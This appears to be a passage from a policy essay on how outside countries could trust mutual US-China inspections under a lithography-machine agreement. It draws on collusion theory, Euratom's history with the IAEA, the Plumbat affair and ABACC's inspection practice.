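During the Korean War, US intelligence agencies concluded that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part and that Soviet pilots were flying combat missions every day, but neither government admitted it. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reviews Carson's book on such episodes, which argues that leaders kept quiet to stop hawks at home from demanding a wider war. No treaty was at stake in Korea, but a president who expected Congress to end the lithography deal would have a similar motive to keep quiet about violations. Winter-Levy points out that satellite images, smartphones and private investigators make such secrets harder to keep today. They would be less useful for detecting lithography machines that are already indoors.

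Rivals do sometimes accuse each other openly, however. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2018) dates the dispute from 1983 to 1993. The radar was huge and satellites could photograph it, so the accusation presumably revealed fewer secrets than naming a defector would have.

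A government may also stay silent to protect a source, even if it wants to expose its rival. If an employee at a Chinese plant had told the CIA about the hidden machines, a detailed accusation could get the employee killed. A vague accusation would be safer, but people might not believe it. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, written during Trump's first term, describes both problems. American officials accused Russia of secret nuclear tests without giving evidence, and Russia called the claim groundless. When they released a video to support their claim that Iran had attacked oil tankers, even some allies questioned it. Byman (2025), in an essay on American intelligence sharing, adds that allies fear the United States will use intelligence to manipulate their decisions, and that American classification rules often bar sharing even when no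 sensitive source is involved.

Outsiders shouldn't rely on a promise in the agreement that the two governments will publish every violation they find. In Carnegie and Carson's model, an enforcer has a strong incentive to break such a promise when it finds a violation that it can't reverse and that would lead others to break the rules if published. Other countries can foresee this, so they suspect hidden violations even when there are none.

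### Trading silence for silence

A government that has broken the rules itself has another reason not to report the other side's violations. If American inspectors find undeclared machines near Shanghai and Chinese inspectors find some in Arizona, each side can keep quiet in exchange for the other's silence.

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Tirole (1985) models such bargains with an employer who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. Suppose the supervisor samples the worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the employer can see every payment between the two, he can easily get honest reports by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. He then pays the worker less when the supervisor reports more faults.

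This doesn't work if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. They then do best by reporting few faults and sharing the extra pay. In Tirole's extreme case, where the employer can observe only that the pieces arrived, the supervisor's report is worthless and the employer might as well not hire a supervisor.

Tirole argues that the secret rewards are usually favours, because money leaves evidence. Workers can reward a helpful foreman by not striking or complaining, and defence contractors hire civil servants they have dealt with. Long relationships make these bargains easier to enforce. The worker also has a good idea of what the supervisor saw, so the worker can tell whether the supervisor has kept the bargain, which the employer usually can't.

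In the lithography case, the inspecting government is the supervisor, the inspected government is the worker, and an outside country is the employer. But each government both inspects and is inspected, which makes a bargain easier because each can stay silent about the other's violations in return for the same, without offering anything else. Tirole's remedies are to move supervisors around often and to bring in independent auditors. Rotation wouldn't prevent a bargain between the governments, because Washington would still be dealing with Beijing even if it changed its inspectors every year. Auditors look more promising, though Tirole asks who would oversee them.

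The comparison is imperfect. An employer can dismiss a supervisor or change their pay, but Japan can do neither to the United States. A supervisor also gains little from ruining a worker, whereas the United States could gain a lot from embarrassing China. And a secret bargain between governments needs many officials to keep quiet, any of whom might leak it. So the theory explains how two governments could collude, but not how likely they are to do so.

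*On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler 2000) shows that in a model like Tirole's, the possibility of collusion costs the employer nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, roughly meaning evidence that others can verify. The result depends on an employer who sets the terms, so it doesn't carry over directly. Still, it suggests that outside countries should prefer photographs, serial numbers and tag records to a statement that all is well. A government could withhold a damaging photograph, but it would have to make the rest of the file consistent without it.

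### How the leniency charge changes when the inspectors are rivals

The leniency charge is the criticism that inspectors who answer only to the inspected states will overlook or soften violations. It usually comes up when the inspectors and the inspected are partners, as with Euratom. It goes like this:

1. The inspectors answer to the states they inspect.
2. Those states would suffer if a violation became public.
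3. The inspectors can overlook or soften a violation without outsiders noticing.
4. So a clean report is weak evidence of compliance.

When rivals inspect each other, the inspectors don't answer to the state they inspect. An American inspector in Shanghai works for the US government and could build a career on finding a hidden machine, so leniency during an inspection is much less likely than it would be between partners. But the inspector reports to a government that signed the deal and may want to preserve it. That government could soften the finding later, and outsiders would be no more likely to notice than if the inspector had softened it.

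Human rights diplomacy offers some evidence of how rivalry affects what states say in public. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments comment on one another's records. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) finds that they tend to criticise adversaries on sensitive issues that threaten the target government's power, and to raise safer topics with friends. Hidden lithography machines would be a sensitive issue, which suggests that a rival would speak up where a partner wouldn't. However, a government that criticises another at the UN usually has no deal with it to lose, whereas the US or China might destroy their agreement by reporting a violation.

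Rivalry also makes accusations less believable. If a country's partner accuses it of a violation, outsiders should take the accusation very seriously, because the partner had good reason to keep quiet. An American accusation against China could be true, or it could be an excuse to leave a deal Washington regrets. Outside countries might need someone to check that accusation as much as a clean report.

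### How much a clean report should change one's mind

To compare these problems, imagine 1,000 versions of the deal's first year, using invented numbers. One government cheats in 100 of them, so before any report is issued, the chance of a violation is 10 percent. The inspectors detect 80 of these 100 violations and never raise a false alarm.

If the governments announce every detected violation, only the 20 that the inspectors missed stay hidden. There are then 920 clean reports, 900 from years without a violation and 20 from years with one, so the chance of a violation after a clean report is 20 ÷ 920, or about 2.2 percent. If the governments announce only half of the detected violations, they hide another 40, and the chance is 60 ÷ 960, or about 6.3 percent. If they never announce any, a clean report provides no information and the chance stays at 10 percent.

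In general, if *p* is the chance of a violation beforehand, *d* the share of violations that inspectors detect and *a* the share of detections that governments announce:

chance of a violation after a clean report = *p*(1 − *da*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *da*) + (1 − *p*)]

An independent check that finds and publishes half of the violations the two governments missed or suppressed would expose 30 of the 60 in the middle case. That would leave 30 ÷ 930, or about 3.2 percent.

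| Detections announced | Chance of a violation after a clean report | With the independent check as well |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Half | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| None | 10% | 5.3% |

Announcing every detection would help more than improving the inspectors. If half of detections are announced, inspectors who caught every violation would lower the chance of a violation after a clean report from 6.3 to 5.3 percent. Keeping the original inspectors and announcing everything they found would lower it to 2.2 percent.

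The result also depends on how likely cheating seemed before the report. A Taiwanese official who initially put the chance of cheating at 30 percent would still put it at about 20 percent after a clean report in the middle case. That initial estimate depends partly on the announcement rate, because a government that expects its rival to keep quiet has more reason to cheat.

Carnegie and Carson's cases give only a rough guide to the announcement rate, because they are long weapons programmes in third countries and some of the sharing was private. Washington shared what it knew in 8 of the 13 cases. Using that share as the announcement rate would give a chance of about 5 percent, but this figure would look more precise than it is.

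A long run of clean reports may not solve the problem either. Suppose that any cheating starts at the outset and continues. If each year's inspection has an independent chance of detecting it, and each detection has an independent even chance of being announced, ten clean reports bring the chance of a violation below 0.1 percent. But if "half" means an even chance that the two governments have a standing agreement to say nothing, ten clean reports only bring it down to about 5.3 percent. Almost all of that remaining chance comes from violations that the governments have agreed to hide. A standing agreement seems at least as plausible as a separate even chance of silence each year, because the reasons for silence would probably last as long as the deal.

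### When the check depends on the parties' data

The independent check cut the chance of a hidden violation from 6.3 to 3.2 percent because it was equally likely to catch any of the 60. If it could review only the files that Washington and Beijing sent, it might still find half of the 20 violations that the inspectors had missed, by checking camera footage and usage records more carefully. But it would find none of the 40 that the governments had suppressed if they had removed the evidence first. The chance would then be 50 ÷ 950, or 5.3 percent. If the missed machines had never appeared in the footage or records, the review would find nothing and the chance would stay at 6.3 percent.

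An outside body can be honest, expert and independent of both parties and still add little. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* attributes the credibility of international findings to technical expertise and to politically independent, rule-bound procedures. Those qualities make the outside body less likely to suppress a finding, but they don't give it new evidence to examine. The IAEA took this problem seriously, describing its 1992 partnership with Euratom as an attempt to save effort without delegating essential inspection work.

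The outside body probably could not be completely independent. It would need some idea of where to look for undeclared machines, and American intelligence would be an obvious source. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence is critical to effective verification, but risky for both national agencies and international inspectors.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) finds that when the IAEA became better at protecting secrets, governments shared more intelligence with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. A lithography inspectorate that could keep secrets might therefore help when Washington wanted to expose a violation but feared exposing its sources. It would help much less when Washington wanted to hide a violation, because Washington would choose which tips to pass on. Carnegie and Carson warn that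 sharing intelligence this way gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. To find violations that both governments wanted to hide, the inspectorate would need its own access to plants, or evidence that neither government controls, such as ASML's sales records.

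## Why was Euratom not trusted to inspect itself?

The argument over Euratom began in 1958, the year its founding treaty took effect. Its inspectors worked for a joint European body rather than the countries they visited, but all six member states belonged to NATO and wanted to build up their nuclear industries. Critics called this "self-inspection". Ten years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on treaty wording that let Euratom keep its inspectors but brought in the IAEA to check their work.

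### A special deal for Europe

Countries that received American research reactors in the 1950s had to let American inspectors visit them, as George Bunn recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). Bunn helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the United States.

Washington gave Euratom better terms by letting it do the inspecting. The United States and the six members signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation on 29 May 1958, according to CVCE's *The causes of the failure*, and a full agreement followed that November. Roland Timerbaev, one of Bunn's Soviet counterparts, writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the Eisenhower administration saw Euratom as a cornerstone of a future United States of Europe.

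Sterling Cole, the American who first headed the IAEA, fought the arrangement and lost. He thought it undermined his agency's main purpose and would lead other regions to demand the same, starting with a "Latinatom".

Euratom's supporters could fairly reply that the IAEA had nothing better to offer. The IAEA first applied safeguards in 1959, to a Japanese research reactor, and had no general rules for inspecting such reactors until 1961. Persbo, Mayo and Peterson (2005) give these dates in *An Overview of the Evolution, Operation and Status of Nuclear Safeguards*, but they think letting Euratom inspect itself did a lot of damage. The arrangement kept IAEA safeguards out of Western Europe until 1978, and the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe responded by refusing international inspectors themselves. The Soviet government had plenty of other reasons for secrecy, so Euratom may have been partly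 an excuse.

### Who objected, and why

The question came up again when the superpowers began negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to make any, and Article III had to specify who would check. The American draft of August 1965 called for IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", where "equivalent" meant Euratom's.

Moscow rejected this. The American intelligence official Hughes (1967) reported in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty* that by April 1967 the Soviets were insisting that Article III mention only the IAEA. Their main fear was a West German bomb, and they had claimed since 1957 that Bonn would use Euratom to get the material for one. They were also demanding more of West Germany than they would accept themselves, since they refused inspections of their own civil reactors.

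American officials were starting to see the problem too. William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency, told President Johnson in December 1966 that the Soviets would never accept a system in which American allies inspected American allies. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, warned that this arrangement would encourage imitations such as a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom". Secretary of State Dean Rusk said on television that he had no doubt Euratom would prevent abuses, but he admitted that he didn't yet know how to convince some 120 other countries. Timerbaev quotes all three men.

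West Germany and Italy resisted most strongly. Neither wanted IAEA inspectors in its plants, because some could be Soviet citizens, and according to Bunn, both governments also had doubts about giving up the option of nuclear weapons for good. In February 1967 the West German negotiator Swidbert Schnippenkoetter said his government preferred to have no safeguards article at all. Failing that, it wanted one that treated nuclear and non-nuclear countries alike, protected Euratom, and relied more on automatic instruments than on inspectors. Belgium and the Netherlands supported the treaty even if it meant some outside inspection, and France stayed out of the talks.

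Countries outside both alliances objected instead to Euratom's special treatment, and could have done so even if its inspectors had been perfect. Alva Myrdal of Sweden wanted one system for every country, and Hussein Khallaf of Egypt wanted IAEA safeguards to be mandatory and uniform.

### Bookkeepers and auditors

In March 1967 the Americans offered Euratom a transition. The IAEA would start by verifying that Euratom's system worked. If the two organisations had not agreed on how to do this within three years, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. The West German government turned down the offer, although its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, thought it acceptable.

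Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, had a better idea. A company's own bookkeepers keep its accounts, and outside auditors check the accounts. Euratom's inspectors could act as the bookkeepers and the IAEA's as the auditors. This did not win over the West German and Italian governments at first, but it gave the negotiators a model.

The negotiators still needed wording that both sides could accept. In the spring or early summer of 1967, Timerbaev suggested to Bunn that countries could make safeguards agreements with the IAEA either alone or jointly. Euratom's members could then negotiate as a group without the treaty having to mention Euratom. The Soviets pointed to a precedent in the new treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America. Neither delegation had permission to compromise, so each told its own capital that the draft came from the other side.

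In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, credits Euratom's member states with the joint option. The two negotiators' accounts are far more detailed and agree with each other, but they aren't fully independent because Timerbaev quotes Bunn's earlier book at length.

The Europeans were slow to agree. In September 1967 the European Commission (1967) noted in a memorandum that the Soviet and American positions were converging. In October the American ambassador Schaetzel told a European commissioner that the Soviet draft was acceptable because it would let Euratom's non-nuclear members negotiate collectively (Schaetzel 1967, *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). West Germany held out until President Johnson wrote to its chancellor in December. On 18 January 1968 the two superpowers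 presented the final text of Article III, under which non-nuclear countries make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States".

This settled that the IAEA would have a role in Euratom's countries, but not how large a role. Euratom's non-nuclear members signed the treaty but put off ratifying it until the IAEA had adopted safeguards standards they could accept. This delay gave them a good deal of bargaining power.

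### What the 1973 agreement allows

The result was a contract between Euratom, seven of its member states and the IAEA, signed in April 1973. The IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany …* (1973), and specialists call it INFCIRC/193 after its document number. These clauses matter most for trust:

- **Article 3.** Euratom applies its safeguards to civil nuclear material in the seven countries. The IAEA applies its own in a way that lets it verify Euratom's findings, and must make "independent measurements and observations".
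- **Article 31 and Protocol Articles 11 and 13.** The IAEA makes full use of Euratom's system. The parties agree on a maximum amount of inspection for each plant, which holds under normal conditions as long as Euratom keeps inspecting and reporting as promised.
- **Protocol Article 14.** Where watching Euratom's inspectors is enough, the IAEA's inspectors watch. They can do more if they find it essential and urgent, and could not have foreseen the need.
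- **Protocol Articles 21 and 22.** Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers from inspections that both attended, and reports on the others. The IAEA normally takes its samples from the same randomly chosen batches as Euratom.
- **Article 9.** Euratom and the member states can reject individual IAEA inspectors. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors.
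- **Article 19.** The Board can act if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons.

Inspectors under this agreement are mostly checking accounts. For each part of a plant they compare two figures:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

If the books show 500 kilograms of uranium and inspectors measure 498, the inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing two kilograms. A lenient inspectorate could hide a theft by accepting a false measurement, which is why the IAEA's right to its own samples matters. Lithography machines would be easier to account for because they can be counted exactly and have serial numbers, so measurement error couldn't explain a missing machine.

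Article 19 is the strongest clause for outsiders because the IAEA does not have to prove that anyone has stolen uranium. If Euratom withheld records and the IAEA could no longer tell whether uranium had been stolen, the Board could report that to all IAEA members and the UN Security Council. Article 22 prevents Euratom from taking the Board's finding to arbitration. A similar rule for lithography would let an outside body announce that it could not confirm a clean report, without accusing either government of cheating.

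The agreement gives outsiders much less access to the evidence than the IAEA has. Article 6 forbids the IAEA from passing on what its inspectors learn, except to its Board and to staff who need it, though it can publish summaries if the countries concerned agree. Egypt would therefore still have to trust an inspecting organisation, but the IAEA's Board included governments from outside Western Europe.

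### Japan wants the same terms

In 1967, Japan and other countries objected to Euratom monitoring itself. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, noted that this widened the split among American allies. Once Euratom was on course to get special terms, Japan sought equally good ones. When it signed the treaty in February 1970, its government declared that Japan's safeguards agreement must not be less favorable than those other countries concluded, alone or jointly. Japan did not ratify the treaty until 1976.

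Japan's agreement with the IAEA, signed the following year, has a protocol much like Euratom's. Japan's national inspectorate makes findings about Japanese plants, and the IAEA verifies them. This is closer to self-inspection than Euratom's inspections were, because only Japan is involved before the IAEA checks the findings. Cole had been right that others would want Euratom's privilege, but Japan's arrangement included IAEA verification.

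A lithography regime could lead to similar demands. If Washington and Beijing later wanted to count machines in South Korea or the Netherlands, those governments could insist on terms no more intrusive than the two powers had accepted themselves. A country that expected to be inspected later would therefore have a reason to care about the bilateral terms from the start.

### From watching to sharing the work

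When the IAEA and Euratom first put the agreement into practice, IAEA inspectors observed Euratom inspectors at plants handling natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium. According to Mildenstein, the IAEA sent as many people as Euratom did so that its inspectors could follow everything. At plants handling plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two organisations formed joint teams.

This was a lot of work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, in *Safeguards in the European Union*, describe one uranium fuel plant where the IAEA alone spent 450 person-days a year, a person-day being up to eight hours of access for one inspector. The IAEA also took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990. Euratom probably took at least as many, although about half the combined total would have been enough. (Both men worked in the IAEA's safeguards department.)

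In April 1992 the two organisations replaced these methods with the New Partnership Approach. Its main rule was "one job, one person". If a task needed one inspector, only one organisation would send somebody, and quality checks would let both rely on the result. They would also share laboratories, train inspectors together, and replace some visits with cameras and automatic measuring equipment.

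| IAEA person-days a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| German uranium fuel plant | 450 | 65 |
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 410 | 290 in 1993 |
| All non-nuclear Euratom countries | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

(Mixed-oxide fuel contains plutonium, so these plants need closer attention.)

The new approach explains only part of the drop. Two large facilities shut during the same period, and the first mixed-oxide plant wasn't fully operating. Persbo and colleagues say closures were the main reason inspections fell. They may be right, but the German uranium plant and the second mixed-oxide plant account for about 500 of the 1,800 days saved, so sharing the work made a real difference too.

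It also revived the old worry that the IAEA would be relying on the organization it was supposed to check if Euratom inspectors did the work and the IAEA read their reports. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told his Board in June 1992 that the partnership had to give the IAEA all the information it needed to reach independent conclusions.

Under the arrangements for ordinary power reactors, a single inspector from either organisation could carry out a quarterly visit, and Euratom's staff could install and remove the surveillance cameras. But the cameras were in sealed, tamper-evident units with devices that recorded where they had been, and staff from both organisations reviewed the footage together in Luxembourg. The IAEA could let Euratom handle its equipment because it could tell afterwards whether Euratom had interfered with it. An outside body with too few inspectors to visit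 every chip plant could likewise let American and Chinese inspectors handle its equipment, provided it controlled the seals and saw the original footage.

Since 2004, an additional protocol has given the IAEA broader powers than Euratom to look for undeclared nuclear material in the EU. IAEA inspectors can demand access at short notice and take environmental samples. Euratom mainly checks declared material and does not routinely take such samples. Mildenstein counts 82 unannounced or short-notice Euratom inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021. IAEA inspectors joined some of these and carried out others alone, without telling even the Commission in advance.

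Euratom and the IAEA still argue about the boundary between their roles. Mildenstein thinks applying "one job, one person" without any Euratom involvement would be legally doubtful. The IAEA now plans its inspections country by country, which is awkward because Euratom's member countries have handed responsibility for safeguards to Euratom. A lithography regime with an outside check would probably have similar disputes, even if everybody complied.

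### The uranium that never reached Genoa

The Plumbat affair is the most famous test of the charge that Euratom was too lenient. In November 1968 the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) in drums labelled "Plumbat", which suggested a lead product. The uranium never arrived. By most accounts, Israeli agents had bought it through front companies and moved it to another ship at sea for Israel's nuclear programme. Israel denied this.

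Euratom discovered that the cargo was missing through a routine check about two months after the ship sailed, according to *Uranium*, a May 1977 TIME investigation. It asked the Italian paint company that was supposed to receive the cargo whether it had arrived, and the company said no. Euratom opened an inquiry, but it had no police powers, so after a few months it asked Western security services for help. The West German authorities began an investigation in 1969 and abruptly dropped it, for reasons TIME could not explain.

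The public found out in 1977, more than eight years after the ship sailed, when Paul Leventhal, a former US Senate aide, described the case at a conference in Salzburg. An unidentified CIA official then said that the agency had known about it but lost interest because neither the ship nor the cargo was American, according to JTA's *Senate committee may probe missing cargo of uranium that disappeared nine years*. In July a British MP asked the government whether any other nuclear material had gone missing in the European Community (Hansard, 1977).

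Plumbat does not fit the charge of leniency very well, because Euratom's accounting revealed the loss and its officials told the governments that could investigate. But neither Euratom nor those governments told the public, which makes this another case of suppressed findings.

The IAEA might not have helped even if the 1973 agreement had been in force. Under that agreement, full IAEA safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, and yellowcake generally is not. Exports of less pure material must be reported to the IAEA if they go to a non-nuclear country outside the agreement, but this cargo's papers listed it as going from Belgium to Italy, both of which were covered. Euratom was tracking the uranium only because its own rules also cover ore. If the material had been purer, Article 68 would have required Euratom to report a suspected large loss to the IAEA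 "without delay". The Board could then have learned of the loss, which would have been harder to keep quiet for eight years.

### Sanctions since 1990

Euratom's record of punishing companies is more mixed. Mildenstein lists eight sanctions decisions between 1990 and 2006. In the first, the Commission placed a German fuel company under administration. The other seven were warnings, the mildest penalty available, and two of them never became public. The list has nothing from before 1990, which may be because operators broke no serious rules for three decades or because the Commission preferred to settle things quietly.

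Five of the eight cases involved sites in Britain or France. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require them to accept IAEA safeguards, though both later volunteered some civil plants. Without Euratom, these sites would have had much less international supervision. A purely lenient inspectorate would have had little reason to confront two of the most powerful governments in the Community.

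In a more awkward case for Euratom, in 2021, IAEA inspectors using their additional powers found undeclared nuclear material at a site in an EU country. The operator had earlier reported the material as used up, discarded or sent to waste, and it had dropped out of the accounts. Mildenstein argues that this was bad bookkeeping and not diversion, and no public evidence suggests otherwise. Still, Euratom was responsible for checking those accounts. The IAEA took no enforcement action, and the Commission issued a warning. Mildenstein presents the case as proof that the two systems complement each other, which seems fair, but it is also a clear example of an outside check finding something that the regional inspectorate had missed.

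### Euratom's defence

Euratom's defenders say that "self-inspection" was a misleading name. The Commission, not the member states, chooses and pays the inspectors, and it only has to consult a state before an inspector's first assignment there. Inspectors have access at all times to the places, records and people they need. If somebody blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask for an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. In the worst cases, the Commission can take away a company's nuclear material. The IAEA has no comparable power over companies, and it needs the state's consent for each inspector it sends.

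Euratom's members also had reasons to watch each other. Timerbaev says Moscow eventually took comfort from this, reasoning that France, Belgium and the Netherlands would not want Germany to have nuclear weapons either.

These are good arguments that Euratom would catch a company cheating, but they are less reassuring about what a government might do openly. Euratom's treaty requires it to make sure that material goes to the use its owner has declared, which need not be peaceful. Euratom is also supposed to help the nuclear industry grow. Other countries wanted to know whether anyone was diverting uranium to bombs. A lithography deal could leave a similar gap if its limits allowed China enough machines to threaten Japan.

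We can't know how far outsiders would have trusted Euratom alone in the long run, because the IAEA has been checking its work since the 1970s. The objectors in 1967 also had different motives, since the Soviets feared West Germany while Sweden and Egypt wanted equal treatment, and the treaty had to satisfy both groups. If the United States and China inspected each other, outsiders who trusted the inspectors could still object to the two countries' special treatment.

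The two superpowers were demanding a check on other countries, which gave the negotiators a great advantage that a lithography regime would lack. The superpowers could draft the article between them, and Johnson could press a West German chancellor who depended on American protection. If the superpowers were the ones being inspected, the demand for an outside check would have to come from countries like West Germany.

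## What makes ABACC's findings acceptable abroad?

The former rivals Brazil and Argentina set out to negotiate with the IAEA in November 1990, eight months before they created ABACC, and they never asked other countries to rely only on their inspections of each other.

### Two agreements in five months

Before 1991 the IAEA inspected only some of the nuclear plants and material in Argentina and Brazil. Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both were developing their own ways to enrich uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Brazil's armed forces had run secret nuclear programmes, and a 1984 document from its National Security Council listed nuclear explosives as an objective, supposedly for peaceful purposes. No good evidence has emerged that either country started building a bomb. Foreign governments couldn't be sure at the time, and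 the United States blocked sales of powerful computers to Brazil's state oil company and universities.

Argentina and Brazil had more evidence about each other's nuclear programmes than other countries did. According to NTI, a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentines visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar the following year. In July 1991 the two governments signed a bilateral agreement that renounced nuclear weapons and created ABACC to verify the promise. The agreement took effect on 12 December, and the next day they signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which made the IAEA responsible for safeguards on all nuclear material in both countries.

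The second agreement came so quickly because the governments had planned it from the start. A chronology in Nuclear Engineering International shows that their November 1990 declaration set up the common accounting system and started the IAEA talks at the same time. In *30 years of ABACC*, ABACC staff members Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues write that the two countries wanted to show the rest of the world that their programmes were peaceful. In *Safeguards in Latin American Countries*, Peixoto (2008) describes more practical benefits of the system, including less international pressure and support for joining the groups that control nuclear exports.

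Suppose Argentine inspectors had found uranium missing from a Brazilian plant in 1992 and nobody could explain it. Under the procedure Marzo and colleagues describe, ABACC's governing Commission informs the country concerned of an anomaly, and informs both countries if one has broken the agreement. The country at fault must then correct the violation. Argentina could have made the finding public, but it would have had reason to keep quiet to protect a valuable deal. Outsiders had no inspectors at plants the IAEA didn't already cover, and no right to see ABACC's reports.

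The Quadripartite Agreement gave the IAEA both. It took effect only in March 1994, about two years after ABACC's first inspections. That gap is a poor test of how far foreigners trusted ABACC alone, because everyone knew the IAEA was coming.

### Inside an inspection

ABACC is a small organisation with its own legal identity, so it could sign the agreement alongside Argentina and Brazil. Its Commission has two members from each country. The permanent Secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians, and the two countries swap the top two posts every year. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the inspectors work part-time, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions from each government's nominees. Each country's inspectors inspect the other country's plants.

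An inspection of a Brazilian fuel plant would go roughly like this:

1. ABACC and the IAEA plan the visit together. ABACC calls up Argentine inspectors and briefs them in Rio de Janeiro on the plant, its accounts and any unresolved problems from earlier visits.
2. At the plant, the Argentine and IAEA inspectors compare the operator's books with its reports. They count and weigh items, measure material with portable instruments, and check seals and camera footage.
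3. If both organisations need samples for a laboratory, they take them together from the same randomly selected items.
4. The Argentine inspectors write a report that includes their own judgement of whether the checks were good enough. ABACC's permanent staff review it and notify Brazil's national authority of the result.
5. ABACC sends its inspection report to the IAEA, which reaches its own conclusion and informs ABACC.

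The two organisations share a lot of equipment. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. Marzo and colleagues count about forty sets of procedures for using instruments jointly. Sharing saves money and reduces disruption at the plants, but a camera fault or a badly chosen sample could mislead both inspectorates.

The text of the Quadripartite Agreement, in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), requires the IAEA to make independent measurements and observations, as Euratom's 1973 agreement did. Its protocol adds that ABACC and the IAEA must each reach their own conclusions. The protocol also repeats the demand for equal terms that Japan made in 1970, promising ABACC treatment no less favourable than the IAEA gives to comparable regional systems.

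The agreement limits how much the IAEA can inspect. At a reactor, for example, it caps routine inspections at 50 inspector-days a year, which is one-sixth of a "man-year" of 300 days. The IAEA can carry out some of these inspections without notice, and can ask for additional special inspections.

### If the two inspectorates disagree

The agreement doesn't require ABACC and the IAEA to reach a common conclusion. Most disputes are about practical matters and go to a Liaison Committee that includes both organisations and both governments. ABACC reported that the committee held its 24th meeting on 3 November 2026. If the IAEA thinks ABACC isn't doing its agreed share of the work, the committee can propose changing the amount of inspection at a plant.

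If the IAEA decided that ABACC's information was inadequate, it could seek a special inspection, but it would need the agreement of ABACC and the country concerned to enter places outside its normal access. If they refused, the dispute could go to the IAEA's Board of Governors or to five arbitrators. The IAEA would choose two arbitrators, ABACC and the two countries would choose another two, and those four would elect the fifth.

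Arbitration could take a long time, so the Board can demand urgent action without waiting for it. As with Euratom, the Board can also report that the IAEA is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, even if ABACC's report is clean. ABACC has no comparable power over the IAEA, so the IAEA's conclusion is the one that counts for a foreign government.

### How much inspecting ABACC does

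ABACC carried out 119 inspections in 2025 and had 98 inspectors to call on. The material they watched came to 4,780 "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb, although much of it is presumably locked up in spent reactor fuel. The figures for 2024 show how the work divides between the countries:

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of a plant's full inventory | 30 | 18 | 48 |
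| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| **All inspections** | **52** | **60** | **112** |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

(ABACC also made 61 visits to check that plants still matched their declared designs. The inspector-days probably include these.)

A quarter of the inspections in Brazil were unannounced, compared with 4 percent in Argentina. Brazil's enrichment plants probably explain much of the difference, because ABACC and the IAEA monitor such plants partly through unannounced visits. Brazil's total was also unusually high that year because moving spent fuel at the Angra 2 power station required inspectors to be there almost continuously from April to September.

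ABACC called up 28 Argentines and 27 Brazilians in 2024. If the Argentines did all the work in Brazil, each spent an average of 14 days there. They had other employers for the rest of the year.

### Would these inspectors go easy on each other?

ABACC's inspectors work in the nuclear industries of Argentina and Brazil. ABACC presents this as an advantage, because people who work with nuclear material know what to look for. But an Argentine engineer who reports a problem at a Brazilian plant might later find Brazilian inspectors at his own workplace. That gives the two industries a reason not to report each other's small problems.

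ABACC's leaders are also on friendly terms with the Brazilian navy, which they have to monitor. In 2024 ABACC's two top officials attended the launch of a navy submarine, and the deputy went to two more navy ceremonies that spring. The navy developed Brazil's centrifuges and is working on a nuclear-powered submarine. The officials' attendance was probably ordinary courtesy, but the people who objected to Euratom in the 1960s would have criticised it strongly.

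Marco Marzo, ABACC's secretary, attributes the acceptance of its findings abroad to the agency's independence from both governments. During a mission, inspectors are supposed to take instructions only from ABACC. In *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (Marzo, 2025), he cites more than 3,500 inspections since the agency began, over 350 of them unannounced, and says the IAEA took part in most. An inspector who wanted to ignore a discrepancy would therefore often have to do so in front of an IAEA colleague who had seen the same records.

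There is no documented case of ABACC inspectors overlooking or softening a violation. ABACC found no evidence of non-compliance in 2024, and the IAEA has consistently concluded that neither Argentina nor Brazil diverted declared nuclear material. Because the IAEA takes its own measurements, its agreement with ABACC is good evidence that no large amount has gone missing from declared plants. It is weaker evidence about small anomalies, which ABACC can settle privately with the country concerned, and it provides little evidence about plants that neither inspectorate has visited.

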